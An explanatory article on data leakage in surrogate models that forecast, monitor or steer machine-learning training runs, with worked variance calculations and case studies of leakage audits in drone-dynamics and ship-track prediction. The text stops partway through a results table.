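# Data leakage in models that predict AI training runs, and how to keep test data separate

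## What is a learned surrogate of a training run, and what counts as leakage?

A training run is one execution of the procedure that produces a machine-learning model. The procedure feeds the model batches of data, measures its error as a number (the loss) and adjusts the model's internal parameters (its weights) to reduce the loss. It repeats these steps thousands or millions of times. Before the run, an engineer chooses a configuration and a random seed. The configuration includes settings such as the learning rate, the batch size, the size of the model and the choice of data. The seed determines chance elements such as the initial weights. During the run, the software logs telemetry, such as the loss, statistics of the gradients (the directions in which the procedure moves the weights) and the overall size, or "norm", of the weights. It also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's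 state from which an engineer can resume the run or start a branch.

Training runs are expensive, and many turn out badly. A learned surrogate is a cheaper model, fitted to records of past runs, that predicts how a new run will go, so that people or software can monitor, stop or adjust it. Engineers build similar surrogates of slow physical simulations. Whether anyone should rely on a surrogate depends on its accuracy on runs that played no part in building it, which is easy to overstate by accident. Leakage occurs when information about the test runs gets into the fitting, tuning or choice of the surrogate. The reported accuracy can then exceed what a user will get on a new run.

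### A fifth of a loss curve in, a final loss out

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, assembled 682 public training runs and hid the last 80% of each. For a pretraining run (the long first stage, in which a language model learns from bulk text), the predictor receives ten numbers, each the mean loss over 2% of the planned budget, along with the configuration, a description of the experiment and excerpts of its code. It predicts the loss at every 10% of the budget from 30% to 100%, where the last value is the final loss, and gives a range around each prediction.

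Losses in different projects have different scales, so Zhao and colleagues divide a forecast's average error by the error of a baseline that repeats the last observed value. The skill score is one minus the geometric mean of these ratios over runs. If the baseline misses by 0.40 and the forecast misses by 0.10, the skill is 0.75. A score of zero means the forecast did no better than the baseline, and a negative score means it did worse. On pretraining runs, Anthropic's general-purpose language model Claude Opus 5 scored 0.70, and the best method that uses only the loss curve scored 0.66.

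The 20% mark is the observation horizon of this task: the point in a run up to which the surrogate may use data. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, give the idea an exact form. Take a run r with configuration h(r), and write τₑ(r) for the telemetry from epoch e, an epoch being one pass through the training data. The information available at horizon k is then

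Iₖ(r) = (h(r), τ₁(r), τ₂(r), …, τₖ(r))

and nothing later. This has consequences that are easy to overlook. One of their signals, the share of inactive units in a late layer of the network, comes from a single measurement, by default in epoch 2, so they leave it out of predictions made after epoch 1. They also drop from the failure test at horizon k every run that had already failed before epoch k, since nobody could have been waiting for a forecast about it.

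### Forecasts, alarms and interventions

People use surrogates for three purposes, and a surrogate that scores well at one may not do well at the others. The simplest is forecasting a run's outcome. Naik and colleagues trained 23,788 small image classifiers for at most 15 epochs each, then predicted final accuracy from the configuration and five epochs of telemetry. Among held-out configurations whose runs ended with a measurable accuracy, the predictions explained 92 to 99% of the variance.

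A monitor is a surrogate with an alarm threshold, whose output people or software use to watch a run in progress. It is judged by how many failures it catches, how early it catches them, and how many false alarms it raises. Zhao and colleagues compared 100 runs that failed with 200 similar runs that did not. When 2% of the budget remained before the failure, the best language models ranked a failing run above a healthy one about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When 10% remained, the figure fell to between 61% and 67%. With one false alarm allowed for every five healthy runs, almost every monitor missed more than half of the failures. Naik and colleagues report a much better result on their own failure task, with the equivalent ranking figure above 99% in all six of their combinations of network and dataset. The difference is probably due more to the tasks than to the predictors.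 Naik and colleagues count any run that finishes below a fixed accuracy threshold as a failure, and their predictor receives the four settings that vary between runs, which already reveal much of the outcome.

A controller is a person or program that changes or stops a run based on predictions. It is judged by how good its decisions are, so a mediocre forecast can be good enough if it ranks the runs correctly. Zhao and colleagues tested this on ten pretraining sweeps, which are sets of runs that vary a few settings around a common design. They replayed each sweep up to the 20% mark and continued only the run that GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model from OpenAI, forecast to end best. On average, the chosen run's final loss was within 1% of the sweep's range from the best final loss. To get as close by keeping the runs that led at the 20% mark, they would have had to continue a quarter of all runs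 in one project and half in the other. On fine-tuning and reinforcement-learning sweeps, the forecasts were no improvement over keeping the leaders, and Zhao and colleagues call their study a pilot. Naik and colleagues offer their predictor as support for human decisions about computing budgets and do not recommend that software terminate runs based on its predictions. A controller also alters the runs that the surrogate is predicting, which raises further problems.

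### Training, validation and test data

Both the network trained in a run and the surrogate have training and validation data. The network's training data might be text or images, and engineers often log its loss on a separate validation set. All of this is input to the surrogate. The surrogate's own training data are past runs, and its validation and test data are other past runs.

Training data are used to fit the surrogate's parameters. Validation data are used for every choice that fitting leaves open, including which type of model to use, which telemetry to include, when to stop fitting, and where to put the alarm threshold. Test data are used only to estimate how the finished surrogate will perform in use. *Model validation in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) classifies data by role rather than by label, so a subset used for early stopping or tuning remains development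 data, whatever its file name. This is because when someone tries twenty versions and keeps the one with the best score, that score partly reflects luck in how well the version suits those particular runs.

Naik and colleagues set aside 20% of the configurations in each combination of network and dataset before they developed any predictor. They compared models, features and horizons on the remaining 80%, splitting it afresh ten times for each comparison. They scored predictors on the set-aside data, called a frozen holdout, only once, at the end.

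### What counts as leakage

The standard definition of leakage, from Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich's *Leakage in Data Mining*, is the introduction of information about the target "which should not be legitimately available to mine from". The longer journal version, *Leakage in data mining* (2012), ties legitimacy to an explicit statement of what the model is for, and recommends strict separation of the learning and prediction stages. For surrogates of training runs, leakage means building or choosing a predictor with information that would not be available in the use for which its accuracy is claimed. For example, a forecast of today's run can legitimately use the final loss of last month's run, but a test that treats last month's run as a new one cannot.

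The damage has a name too. Optimism is the amount by which a reported score exceeds the score in the intended use:

optimism = reported score − expected score in the intended use

The second term is usually unknown when a paper appears, so readers have to judge optimism from the procedure.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sorted the known errors into eight types under three headings.

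**Leakage can occur when training and test data are not cleanly separated.** In the simplest case, there is no test set. More often, a researcher computes something on the whole dataset before splitting it, for example to fill in missing values or pick the most predictive features, or the same record ends up in both sets. Run logs are prone to duplicates. Naik and colleagues found that 200 runs in one part of their data had been exported twice, and removed the redundant copies. The two copies were identical to the byte for 40 of these runs and had slightly different telemetry for the rest.

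**Features that are not legitimate.** Kapoor and Narayanan cite a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A similar problem arose among the failure monitors of Zhao and colleagues. A simple threshold on the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, outperformed the rest. But the labels for 38 of the 100 failures were based on that same quantity, so the rule was partly using the label to predict itself. Zhao and colleagues point this out and keep the rule separate from their comparison.

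In one type of leakage, **the test data do not come from the population of interest**. This happens when a model predicts the past from the future, when training and test samples depend on one another, or when the test cases are a skewed selection. One example is a study that claims to predict gene mutations in new patients but tests on more images from patients in the training set. Another is a study of autism diagnosis that leaves out borderline cases, which are hard to diagnose. A sample can also be skewed toward hard cases. Naik and colleagues deliberately drew extra configurations from near the border between success and failure, and they warn that their error rates describe that population, not an ordinary sweep.

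Other authors classify leakage differently. According to *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026), Kaufman and colleagues distinguish illegitimate features from illegitimate training examples. Roth sorts leaks by the statistical mechanism that determines how much they inflate a score. The three headings above are the most widely used and are sufficient here.

Kapoor and Narayanan based their taxonomy on 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields, which found errors affecting 294 papers. All 22 reviews found leakage. (The preprint, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gave 329 papers, but the published version replaced that figure.) They have continued the list on a Princeton University website of the same name, which covered 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers at its last update, in May 2024. These counts of affected papers are little help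 in estimating how common leakage is. Kapoor and Narayanan regard their count as a lower bound, because most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. No field in the table concerns the prediction of training runs, so the survey gives reason to suspect leakage there but doesn't measure it.

Leakage can change a study's conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan reanalyzed studies that had claimed a large advantage for complex machine-learning models in forecasting civil wars. After they corrected the leaks, the complex models did not perform meaningfully better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

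### Which question does the score answer?

Kapoor and Narayanan count dependence between training and test data as leakage unless the claim concerns cases with the same dependence. This exception matters more for training runs than the rest of their taxonomy. The same split can therefore be sound for one claim and leaky for another. Baygin and colleagues make the same point about the score, which may be "computed correctly but answer an easier prediction question".

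For surrogates of training there are at least four such questions.

| What is new in the test data | What the surrogate already has | Use for which the score holds |
|---|---|---|
| A checkpoint of a known run | Other checkpoints of the same run | Filling gaps in the record of that run |
| A seed | Runs with the identical configuration | Repeating a familiar experiment |
| A configuration | Runs with other settings from the same sweep | Completing or extending the sweep |
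| A kind of training | Runs on other data, architectures or algorithms | Starting work that the records do not cover |

Leakage, in this sense, is a mismatch between the question someone tested and the one they claim to have answered. The questions in the table usually get harder from top to bottom, and the differences in difficulty can be large. Naik and colleagues fitted a predictor to runs of one network, ResNet-18, on the image collection CIFAR-10. On new configurations of the same network and collection, its forecasts of final accuracy missed by 3.2 percentage points on average. When they applied it to runs of the same network on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures, it missed by 31.3 points, whereas a predictor fitted to Fashion-MNIST runs missed by 3.8. Much of the extra error came from scale, since typical accuracies on the two collections differ by about 22 points. How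 well a predictor transfers also depends on which output is tested, as the transferred predictor could still tell the better half of the Fashion-MNIST runs from the worse half, ranking a random pair correctly 92% of the time.

Holding out a sweep can also make a large difference. Zhao and colleagues refitted NCPL, a published predictor that estimates a run's loss from its numeric settings, to a pool of past runs. Its skill was 0.79 when the pool included other runs from the test run's sweep and 0.28 when that sweep was held out. A team that has finished most of a sweep and wants to know how the remaining runs will end can fairly quote 0.79, because it already has other runs from that sweep. For a team about to launch a new design, 0.79 reflects leakage, and 0.28 is the better guide.

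Repeating the test does not expose such a mismatch. Baygin and colleagues observe that a score can be stable over many random splits and still measure performance on the wrong task, because every split puts related records in both the training and test sets. Holding out whole configurations may not fully separate the test data either. Naik and colleagues varied only four settings across thousands of runs, so they concede that some frozen configurations are probably very close to ones used in development. They add that this may partly explain why a single epoch of telemetry already predicts so well.

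## How does information about test runs reach the surrogate?

Information about test runs can reach a surrogate by nine common routes. One is near-identical configurations, which Naik and colleagues suspect in their own holdout. Four of the routes can occur even when the code has no mistakes, because training and test data come from the same run, configuration, branching history or sweep. In the other five, some step, from computing features to choosing the final version, uses data that nobody forecasting a new run would have.

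### Checkpoints of one run

Suppose researchers want to predict a language model's benchmark score from easily computed statistics of a checkpoint, such as its loss and weight norm. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, accompanies a suitable release of 380 checkpoints from the training of six language models, along with the logs. The researchers shuffle the checkpoints and hold out a fifth of them. Five of the six models have between 68 and 70 checkpoints each, so a held-out checkpoint from one of these has, on average, about 54 others from the same model in the training data, including some from shortly before or after it. The surrogate can therefore do well by identifying the model and interpolating between the scores of nearby checkpoints.

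A surrogate can identify runs without a column of run names. The configuration is constant within a run and usually differs between runs, so it effectively serves as a run identifier. Telemetry can also identify a run. For example, a weight norm may drift slowly within a run but have quite different values in different runs.

Baygin and colleagues give a medical parallel in which 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people count as only 30 independent units if the claim is about new people. Counted the same way, the 380 checkpoints are six units at most.

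### Why a shared run is enough

A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let yᵢⱼ be the outcome at checkpoint j of run i, and write it as

yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here μ is the overall mean. The run effect aᵢ shifts all checkpoints of run i by the same amount and has variance A across runs. The noise eᵢⱼ is specific to one checkpoint and has variance E. We assume that the noise terms are independent, that μ, A and E are known, and that the features identify the run but carry no other information.

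If the training data contain n checkpoints of run i, their average differs from μ by aᵢ plus noise of variance E/n. The surrogate can estimate aᵢ by multiplying this difference by a weight w between 0 and 1. The expected squared error of the estimate is

A(1 − w)² + w²E/n

The first term is the cost of shrinking a real effect, and the second is the cost of trusting noise. The sum is smallest at w = nA/(nA + E), where it equals AE/(nA + E). The held-out checkpoint also has its own noise, which nothing in the training data predicts, so the expected squared error of the forecast is

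known run: E + AE/(nA + E)

For a run with no checkpoints in the training data, the features match nothing. The best forecast is μ, and the error is

new run: E + A

If A = 4, E = 1 and n = 9, the error is 1 + 4/37, or about 1.11, for a known run and 5 for a new one. R-squared, the share of variance explained, is one minus the error divided by the total variance, which is also 5. R-squared is therefore about 0.78 if the team splits by checkpoint and 0 if it splits by run. This surrogate uses no information about what makes a run go well, so if the claim is about new runs, the entire 0.78 is overestimate. With only one training checkpoint from the same run, R-squared would still be 0.64.

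The score under the checkpoint split is also little help in choosing between surrogates. Suppose a second surrogate has features that account for half of the variance of the run effect in any run, old or new. Its error on a new run is 3 instead of 5, which gives an R-squared of 0.40. Under the checkpoint split, it scores 0.779, compared with 0.778 for the worthless surrogate.

Real checkpoints are likely to leak more than the formula implies. Neighbouring checkpoints have similar weights, so their noise tends to be similar. A surrogate that copies the nearest neighbour therefore predicts both the run effect and part of the noise.

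### Seeds of one configuration

The argument extends to larger groups. Add a configuration effect with variance C, shared by all seeds of a configuration, and a sweep effect with variance S, shared by all runs of a sweep. If the training data hold m other seeds of the test run's configuration, with one outcome each, the formula keeps its form. C takes the place of A, A + E takes the place of E, and m takes the place of n:

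known configuration: (A + E) + C(A + E)/(mC + A + E)

With plenty of training data, the second term vanishes, and the remaining error comes only from effects that the test run does not share with the training data. The table gives this error for made-up variances of S = 5, C = 3, A = 1 and E = 1, again with features that only identify the group.

| Already in the training data | Remaining error | R-squared |
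|---|---|---|
| Other checkpoints of the test run | E = 1 | 0.9 |
| Other seeds of its configuration | A + E = 2 | 0.8 |
| Other configurations of its sweep | C + A + E = 5 | 0.5 |
| Nothing related | S + C + A + E = 10 | 0 |

How much a shared configuration gives away depends on how much seeds matter, and in at least one case they matter very little. Zhao and colleagues report that in one of their sweeps the final losses of runs that differed only in the seed had a standard deviation of 0.006 nats, the unit in which they measure loss. In a sweep of 72 small language models, a change to the code raised the final loss by 0.116 nats, about 19 times as much. That sweep had 12 configurations with six seeds each. Had someone fitted a surrogate to a random 80% of the 72 runs, a held-out run would have had about four of its five sibling seeds in the training data. If the seeds scattered as little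 there as in the other measurement, a surrogate that memorised one average for the runs with the code change and one for the runs without it would explain about 99% of the variance that those two sources produce. (Zhao and colleagues used this sweep to question general-purpose language models, so the problem does not affect their result.)

Two executions can also share both the configuration and the seed. This probably happened with most of the runs that Naik and colleagues found exported twice. They attribute the differences in telemetry between the copies to ordinary non-determinism in the hardware and its software. A search for identical rows would have missed these pairs, leaving them in the data as apparently separate runs. The pairs were concentrated near the boundary between success and failure, where forecasting without leaked data is hardest and a near-copy in the training data helps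 most.

### Runs of one sweep

Besides similar settings, runs in a sweep usually share code, training data, a tokenizer (the program that cuts text into units for the model) and a logging method, all of which affect the level and shape of the loss curve. A surrogate can pick up these effects without any description of the sweep. One of the simplest predictors Zhao and colleagues tested finds the five past runs whose early curves most resemble the test run's and averages the rest of those curves. When the pool of past runs includes the test run's own sweep, the five are likely to come from that sweep.

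Such overlap is normal in a collection of logs. Before Zhao and colleagues separated the sweeps, 82% of the runs available for training and validating one of their predictors belonged to the same sweep family as at least one test run. In one group of fine-tuning runs, all the test runs came from a single sweep, and so did 69 of the 71 runs in the training pool.

A common cause can also link runs that nobody would classify as one sweep. The K2 Team trained four of its models, from 3.7 to 36 billion parameters, on the same text with the same recipe. The smallest and largest by total size received the same batches as each other at every step, and the other two also matched each other. When the K2 Team rescaled the four loss curves to end at the same level, the curves followed nearly the same path. A surrogate fitted to three of these runs would probably forecast the fourth very well. That result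 would be useful to anyone about to train a fifth model on the same text, but it would be weak evidence that the surrogate could forecast a model trained on different text.

### Restarts and abandoned branches

Large runs rarely proceed straight from start to end. When the loss jumps, engineers return to an earlier checkpoint and train again from there, and the steps they discard stay in the logs. The result is a tree of trajectories that share their early steps. A set of runs that resume from or branch off one another is called a lineage.

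*K2-V2* (2025), the K2 Team's earlier report on a 70-billion-parameter model, describes how such a tree forms. A program monitored the loss over a sliding window of recent steps. If the lowest loss in the window exceeded one threshold and the highest exceeded another, the program restarted training from the most recent checkpoint. Afterwards, the K2 Team joined the surviving segments into a "clean" run. It treated the discarded branches as candidate failures and kept those that had clearly deviated from the clean run before they ended.

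This is a natural way to collect examples for a failure monitor, and the logs of *K2-Horizon* contain many more. For its largest model, with 375 billion parameters, the K2 Team counted 154 loss spikes on the path to the final weights and 222 on branches that it later discarded. The number of independent events is far below 376, because a spike is counted again each time a restarted run repeats it. In one episode, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555. The run restarted from step 199,500, and five of the six attempts that reached step 199,538 spiked within a few steps of it. The K2 Team got past this point by going back to step 196,000, but new spikes then appeared near step 200,520. The run restarted from step 200,500 more than forty times, and training moved on only after a return to step 200,000.

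Suppose someone builds a failure monitor from these logs, treating each attempt as a run and splitting the attempts at random. An observation horizon at 20% of training lies more than 150,000 steps before step 200,500, so all forty-odd attempts have the same telemetry up to the horizon. The monitor can correctly predict the outcome of every held-out attempt from that checkpoint by repeating the outcome attached to the identical record in its training data. With a later horizon, the records differ slightly but are still near-copies.

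An engineer watching the twentieth attempt has the logs of the first nineteen and would be right to use them. But a high score on this task doesn't show whether the monitor would catch the first spike in a different model's run. *K2-Horizon* gives some reason to doubt that it would. The K2 Team tested whether the gradient norm warns of a spike and found a clear signal only in the last ten steps before the spike began, when the norm rose. That rise may already be part of the spike. An impressive early-warning score from a random split of these branches should therefore raise suspicion.

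Because of branches, the order of steps can also differ from the order of events. The K2 Team measures spikes on discarded branches against the surviving trajectory, using a rolling median of its loss over a window that covers 1% of training and ends at the current step. One large spike began at step 84,114 on a branch that the team discarded when it returned to step 82,001. If the window covers 1% of that phase's 210,000 steps, it reaches back to step 82,014, so every value in it comes from the second attempt, which did not exist when the spike occurred. This is harmless in a retrospective count of spikes, which is how the K2 Team used the median. But a monitor that took the same median as input would receive information from the future, since the surviving trajectory exists over those steps only because someone abandoned the other branch.

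Lineages also extend across stages of training. The *K2-Horizon* release contains 58 training logs for its six models, and each stage generally starts from an earlier stage's weights. For most of the models, the second major stage starts from an average of several checkpoints, so a run can have more than one parent. Splitting by log file would separate parent runs from the runs that start from their weights. Zhao and colleagues kept each lineage on one side of their split. Their test release for pretraining and fine-tuning uses 589 runs, and they had to reserve another 20 after following the recorded links. Such records are seldom complete, and the number of related runs depends on which links count. Under a broader definition that also connects runs by sweep family and alternative names, 462 of the 918 runs in one of their training pools are linked to a run used for evaluation.

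### Features computed after the observation horizon

A feature can leak even when it looks like a setting chosen in advance. Zhao and colleagues included 232 runs uploaded by individual developers and groups to the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models. The description of each run gave its peak learning rate, the shape of its learning-rate schedule and the length of its warmup (the initial period in which the rate rises), all computed from the complete learning-rate log. When Zhao and colleagues recomputed these fields from only the first 20% of the log, the task's horizon, the schedule label changed for 118 of the 232 runs. The other two fields changed for only two runs. For 17 reinforcement-learning runs, they also calculated the planned number of steps from the complete log, and that number determines where the 20% mark falls.

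The harm here is probably limited. Engineers normally choose a schedule before the run begins, so the complete log mostly repeats what a forecaster could have read in the configuration. But if someone lowered the learning rate halfway through or stopped the run early because of how training was going, the schedule reflects the events that the surrogate is supposed to predict.

Smoothing is a less visible source of the same error. A centred moving average over 101 steps, read at step 1,000, includes values from steps 1,001 to 1,050. Rescaling can be worse. To compare the loss curves of its four models, the K2 Team divided each curve by its median over the last 1% of steps, which is reasonable in a chart. But if a surrogate received both the raw and the rescaled loss at the horizon, it could divide the raw loss by the rescaled loss and recover the final loss almost exactly.

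### Scaling and other steps fitted on all runs

Many pipelines put features on a common scale by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Some then replace the features with principal components, the few directions along which the data vary most. If a researcher estimates the means, standard deviations and components from all the runs, the test runs affect those estimates.

These steps don't use the outcomes of the test runs, but they can still leak useful information, because extreme telemetry is often a sign of failure. Suppose that three runs diverge in an unusual way, with enormous weight norms in one layer, and that all three are in the test set. If the components are fitted to every run, one of them may mostly capture that layer's weight norms, because those three runs dominate the variance. If the components are fitted to the training runs alone, that one might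 not appear, and the surrogate would miss a type of failure that was absent from its training data. Zhao and colleagues avoid the problem for several of their predictors by scaling each run's early curve with statistics of that curve alone.

The damage is greater if the step uses outcomes. Suppose a researcher has 40 runs and 1,000 telemetry features, none of which is actually related to the final loss. By chance, the best feature will typically have a correlation of about 0.5 with the final loss. If the researcher chooses that feature using all 40 runs and splits them afterwards, the correlation will be present in the test runs too, because they helped to select the feature. Baygin and colleagues warn that choosing features before validation can cause severe bias.

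### Labels and alarm thresholds

The definition of a failed run can depend on the test data. In one task, Naik and colleagues predict whether a run will finish in the better half of its group. They compute the dividing line, the median final accuracy, from the training portion only. They set the accuracy thresholds that define failure, such as 45% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, before generating any data.

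An alarm threshold leaves more room for error because it directly affects a monitor's reported success. If someone plots catches against false alarms on the test runs and reports the best point, they have used the test outcomes to set the threshold. A threshold can also be specific to one run. The program that monitored the largest *K2-Horizon* model restarted it when the loss stayed above 0.97 for ten steps and exceeded 1.2 at least once. The 0.97 limit was well above the model's average loss at the end of the first phase of pretraining, which was 0.88. After the K2 Team changed the mixture of training text, the loss averaged 0.98 even at the end of the second phase, so the same limit would have filtered out very little. The K2 Team notes that such thresholds need retuning when the range of the loss shifts. Testing the monitor on the same run used to choose the thresholds would hide that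 need.

Outcomes can even influence which runs exist. Naik and colleagues trained a first batch of networks, fitted a classifier to their successes and failures, and used it to place about half of the second batch near the estimated boundary between the two. They set aside the frozen holdout only afterwards, so the outcomes of some runs now in the holdout helped determine where the training configurations lie. Their argument that the classifier cannot leak into the final evaluation, because it does not predict outcomes for the study, is therefore slightly too strong. With thousands of runs in each batch, though, any single outcome moved the boundary very little, and the effect on the scores is likely to be negligible.

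### Tuning on test scores

Choosing between versions of a surrogate by their test scores turns the test runs into validation data. This can happen over several weeks, as a researcher checks the test score, adds a feature, checks again and keeps the change if the score went up. In a small example from one comparison, Zhao and colleagues select the best trained method for each source of runs after the scores are known, and they note that this makes the trained methods look better.

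### Forecasters that already hold the test logs

Information about test runs can also reach the surrogate through the training text of a general-purpose language model, which a researcher can use as a forecaster without fitting anything. The split between training and test runs then offers no protection, because the model's developer chose that text and had no reason to exclude the test runs. All the runs in the benchmark of Zhao and colleagues are public, as are the *K2-Horizon* logs. A model that was trained on a run's log might recall how the run ended.

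Zhao and colleagues could not rule out recall directly, because the training data cutoffs of two of their models are undocumented. Their best evidence is indirect and comes from 129 runs that new owners created after Zhao and colleagues had trained a small forecaster of their own. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both had a skill score of 0.74 on these runs. Their scores on the main pretraining and fine-tuning runs were 0.66 and 0.65. The comparison is loose because the two sets of runs may differ in difficulty, but a forecaster that depended on recall should have done worse on the new runs.

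Retrieval can put test data directly into the model's prompt. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues searched a database of up to 1,726 past runs for the three whose configurations most resembled the test run's, and added their complete curves to the prompt. If the test run had been in the database, perhaps under another name, the prompt would have contained the 80% of the curve the model was supposed to predict. A sibling from the same sweep would have been nearly as informative, so Zhao and colleagues excluded the test run's sweep family from the search. Retrieval still reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's error by 39%. For questions where some retrieved runs came from a related sweep in the same series of experiments, the reduction was a similar 42%, so close relatives do not seem to account for the benefit. A language model with a search tool needs a similar restriction. When Zhao and colleagues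 let models search for literature and code, they filtered out the test run's own project.

### What more data and regularisation would change

For shared runs, neither collecting more runs nor using regularisation, which penalises complicated fits, is enough to prevent these problems, as the formula for a known run shows. The formula does not include the number of runs, so with nine checkpoints per run in the training data, the worthless surrogate scores 0.78 whether there are a hundred runs or a hundred thousand. Saving more checkpoints per run makes the problem slightly worse, because the score rises towards A/(A + E), which is 0.8 in the example. A larger variety of runs can help the surrogate learn patterns that carry over to new runs. This narrows the gap between reported and true accuracy by raising the true accuracy, but barely changes the reported figure.

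Regularisation corresponds to a smaller weight w on what the surrogate has memorised about the run. Cutting w to one half would still leave an R-squared of about 0.59. A team that tunes the penalty on validation checkpoints from the same runs would also have no reason to cut w that far, because the best-scoring weight is 36/37, which is close to no penalty.

The remaining routes respond differently.

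| Route | Effect of more data | Effect of stronger regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Features from after the horizon | None, or a better fit to the leaked feature | Little, because the leaked feature predicts so well |
| Scaling or components fitted on all runs | Usually shrinks, as each test run counts for less | Some reduction |
| Features selected with test outcomes | Shrinks: with 4,000 runs, the chance correlation of 0.5 falls to about 0.05 | Some reduction, if the selection itself is stricter |
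| Labels that overlap with the features | None | None |
| Thresholds or versions chosen on test scores | Shrinks with more independent test runs, but not with more training runs | Little, because the choice comes after fitting |
| A forecaster or database that holds the test logs | Can grow, because a larger collection is more likely to include them | None for a database; little for a finished language model |

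More data therefore helps when the leak depends on chance patterns in a small sample. But if the training data contain the answer, or something closely related to it, a larger dataset can leave the reported score just as wrong while making it look more precise.

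## What do controlled leakage experiments on other predictive models show?

How much a leak inflates a score depends on how much the related cases have in common, so researchers have to measure it. Several have measured it in models that forecast the flight of a small drone, the movements of ships and the gait of patients. The data for these models come in groups, such as the samples from one flight or the voyages of one ship, much as checkpoints come in runs. The measured effects range from no detectable change to a two-thirds reduction in apparent error.

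### Keeping the test set fixed

Comparing a model's scores under a random split and a split that keeps groups whole can misstate the effect of leakage, because the two test sets differ and one may be easier. Raisi and Nazarzehi Had (2026), in *Protocol before progress*, forecast ship positions from Danish traffic data. One model's one-hour forecasts were off by 2.23 km when no ship appeared in both the training and test data. When they split the data by date and let ships appear in both, the error was 1.94 km, or 13% lower. But a rule that assumes each ship keeps its speed and course also did 12% better on the second test set. The ratio of the model's error to the rule's was nearly the same on both test sets, at 0.627 and 0.619, so most of the 13% seems to come from easier test cases.

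Removing leakage can also change the amount of training data. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) covers classifiers that take windows of sensor data, which are short excerpts from a longer recording. When windows of 700 samples start s samples apart, neighbours share (700 − s)/700 of their content. Under a random split, raising s from 2 to 100 lowered class-averaged precision by a median of 0.256. Raising s removes near-copies of the test windows from the training set, but it also cuts the training set to about a fiftieth of its size. The study's check on the effect of a smaller training set covers only a doubling of s, so it is unclear how much of the 0.256 drop was due to leakage.

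A better design changes only the training data. Let T be a fixed test set and S a clean training set with no data from the groups in T. The researcher removes a subset D of S and puts in an equally large set C from the groups in T:

S′ = (S \ D) ∪ C, with |C| = |D|

The researcher then trains the same model on S and on S′, with the same seeds, training budget and validation data, and tests both versions on T:

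inflation = error on T after training on S − error on T after training on S′

The validation data must also stay clean and identical, or information about the test groups could affect when training stops. If the claim is about new groups, this difference estimates the optimism that C causes. The estimate may be slightly too low, because removing D also removes some useful training data.

### An audit of drone flights

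Shulman (2026), in *Evaluation-Recording Contamination in Learned Nano-Quadrotor Dynamics*, applied this design to flight logs from a 27-gram four-rotor drone. The logs record the drone's position, velocity, orientation and motor commands 100 times a second. A small neural network learns to predict how the drone's state changes over the next hundredth of a second. To forecast further ahead, Shulman feeds each prediction back into the network with the logged motor commands, so errors accumulate over the rollout. The audit tests only prediction, although a controller could use such a model to choose its commands.

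Shulman set aside 26 of the 106 usable flights for testing and fixed 50 starting points in each, which gives 1,300 rollouts. Eight other flights supplied 2,000 validation windows, and the rest supplied 16,000 training windows. For the contaminated version, Shulman replaced 4,000 of the training windows (25%) with windows from the test flights. Shulman then trained 20 pairs of networks, with one network in each pair trained on the clean data and the other on the contaminated data, both using the same seed. None of the 20 seeds had been used in earlier experiments.

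Some rollouts diverge, which means that the predicted position runs away from the true one. Many evaluations average the error over the surviving rollouts only, so a model can look better by failing on the hardest cases. Shulman's failure-aware error keeps all N rollouts:

E(h) = √( (1/N) Σ dᵢ² )

Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and true positions at horizon h, capped at 2 m and set to 2 m if rollout i has diverged. If nine rollouts miss by 0.2 m and a tenth diverges, the error over the survivors is 0.2 m and the failure-aware error is 0.66 m.

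Before training any of the 40 networks, Shulman preregistered the failure-aware error at 1 s as the main outcome and set two conditions for confirming inflation: contamination had to lower the error by at least 10%, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference had to lie entirely below zero. Contamination lowered the error by 12.1%, from 0.299 to 0.262 m, but the interval (−0.0735 to 0.0011 m) extended slightly above zero, so the preregistered test did not confirm inflation.

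The result depended on the choice of metric. Over the surviving rollouts alone, the error fell from 0.295 to 0.253 m and the interval ran from −0.0728 to −0.0104 m, which would have met both parts of the rule. But this conventional error excludes rollouts that diverged, and the contaminated networks diverged slightly more often (in 0.2% of rollouts, compared with 0.1%).

Contamination also lowered the error in the secondary results. The reduction was 17.8% at 0.5 s and 10.4% at 2 s. For a second network, which received the drone's position only relative to its planned path, the reduction was 16 to 17% at all three horizons. The intervals for all these reductions exclude zero. Shulman did not correct for testing several outcomes and does not let these results override the main one.

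An earlier, exploratory experiment had shown a larger gap, but an independent review found that the clean and contaminated training sets differed in size and that the validation data could include test flights. It also found that Shulman had added seeds after seeing results and had left out diverged rollouts. Each of these problems could create or exaggerate a gap, so Shulman used the experiment only to generate hypotheses.

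The interval in the main experiment is wide because the effect of contamination varied so much between flights. On the 12 flights that traced a three-leafed loop, contamination raised the error by only 0.002 m on average. On the single flight that used a test signal designed to excite many frequencies, it lowered the error by 0.376 m, and that flight accounts for about two fifths of the average effect. Differences between flights account for 95.9% of the variance of the average and differences between seeds for 1.1%, so training more networks would have narrowed the interval very little. With twice as many similar flights and the same average difference, the interval would run from about −0.063 to −0.010 m.

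The result is best read as inconclusive. The estimates consistently suggest inflation of 10 to 18%. Shulman describes the treatment as deliberately strong, with 90.5% of the added windows falling within the 2-second segments used for testing.

### Larger ship models gain more from familiar ships

Raisi and Nazarzehi Had's models read three hours of the position reports that a ship broadcasts by radio and forecast its track for the next three. They mainly tested TrAISformer, a published model that uses the same transformer architecture as modern language models and predicts a ship's position by choosing among small cells on a map. They trained it at five sizes, using two data splits for each size. The table gives its error one hour ahead as a fraction of the error from assuming constant speed and course, which corrects for differences in test-set difficulty.

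| Parameters (millions) | Test ships absent from training | Random windows | Apparent reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.682 | 0.610 | 11% |
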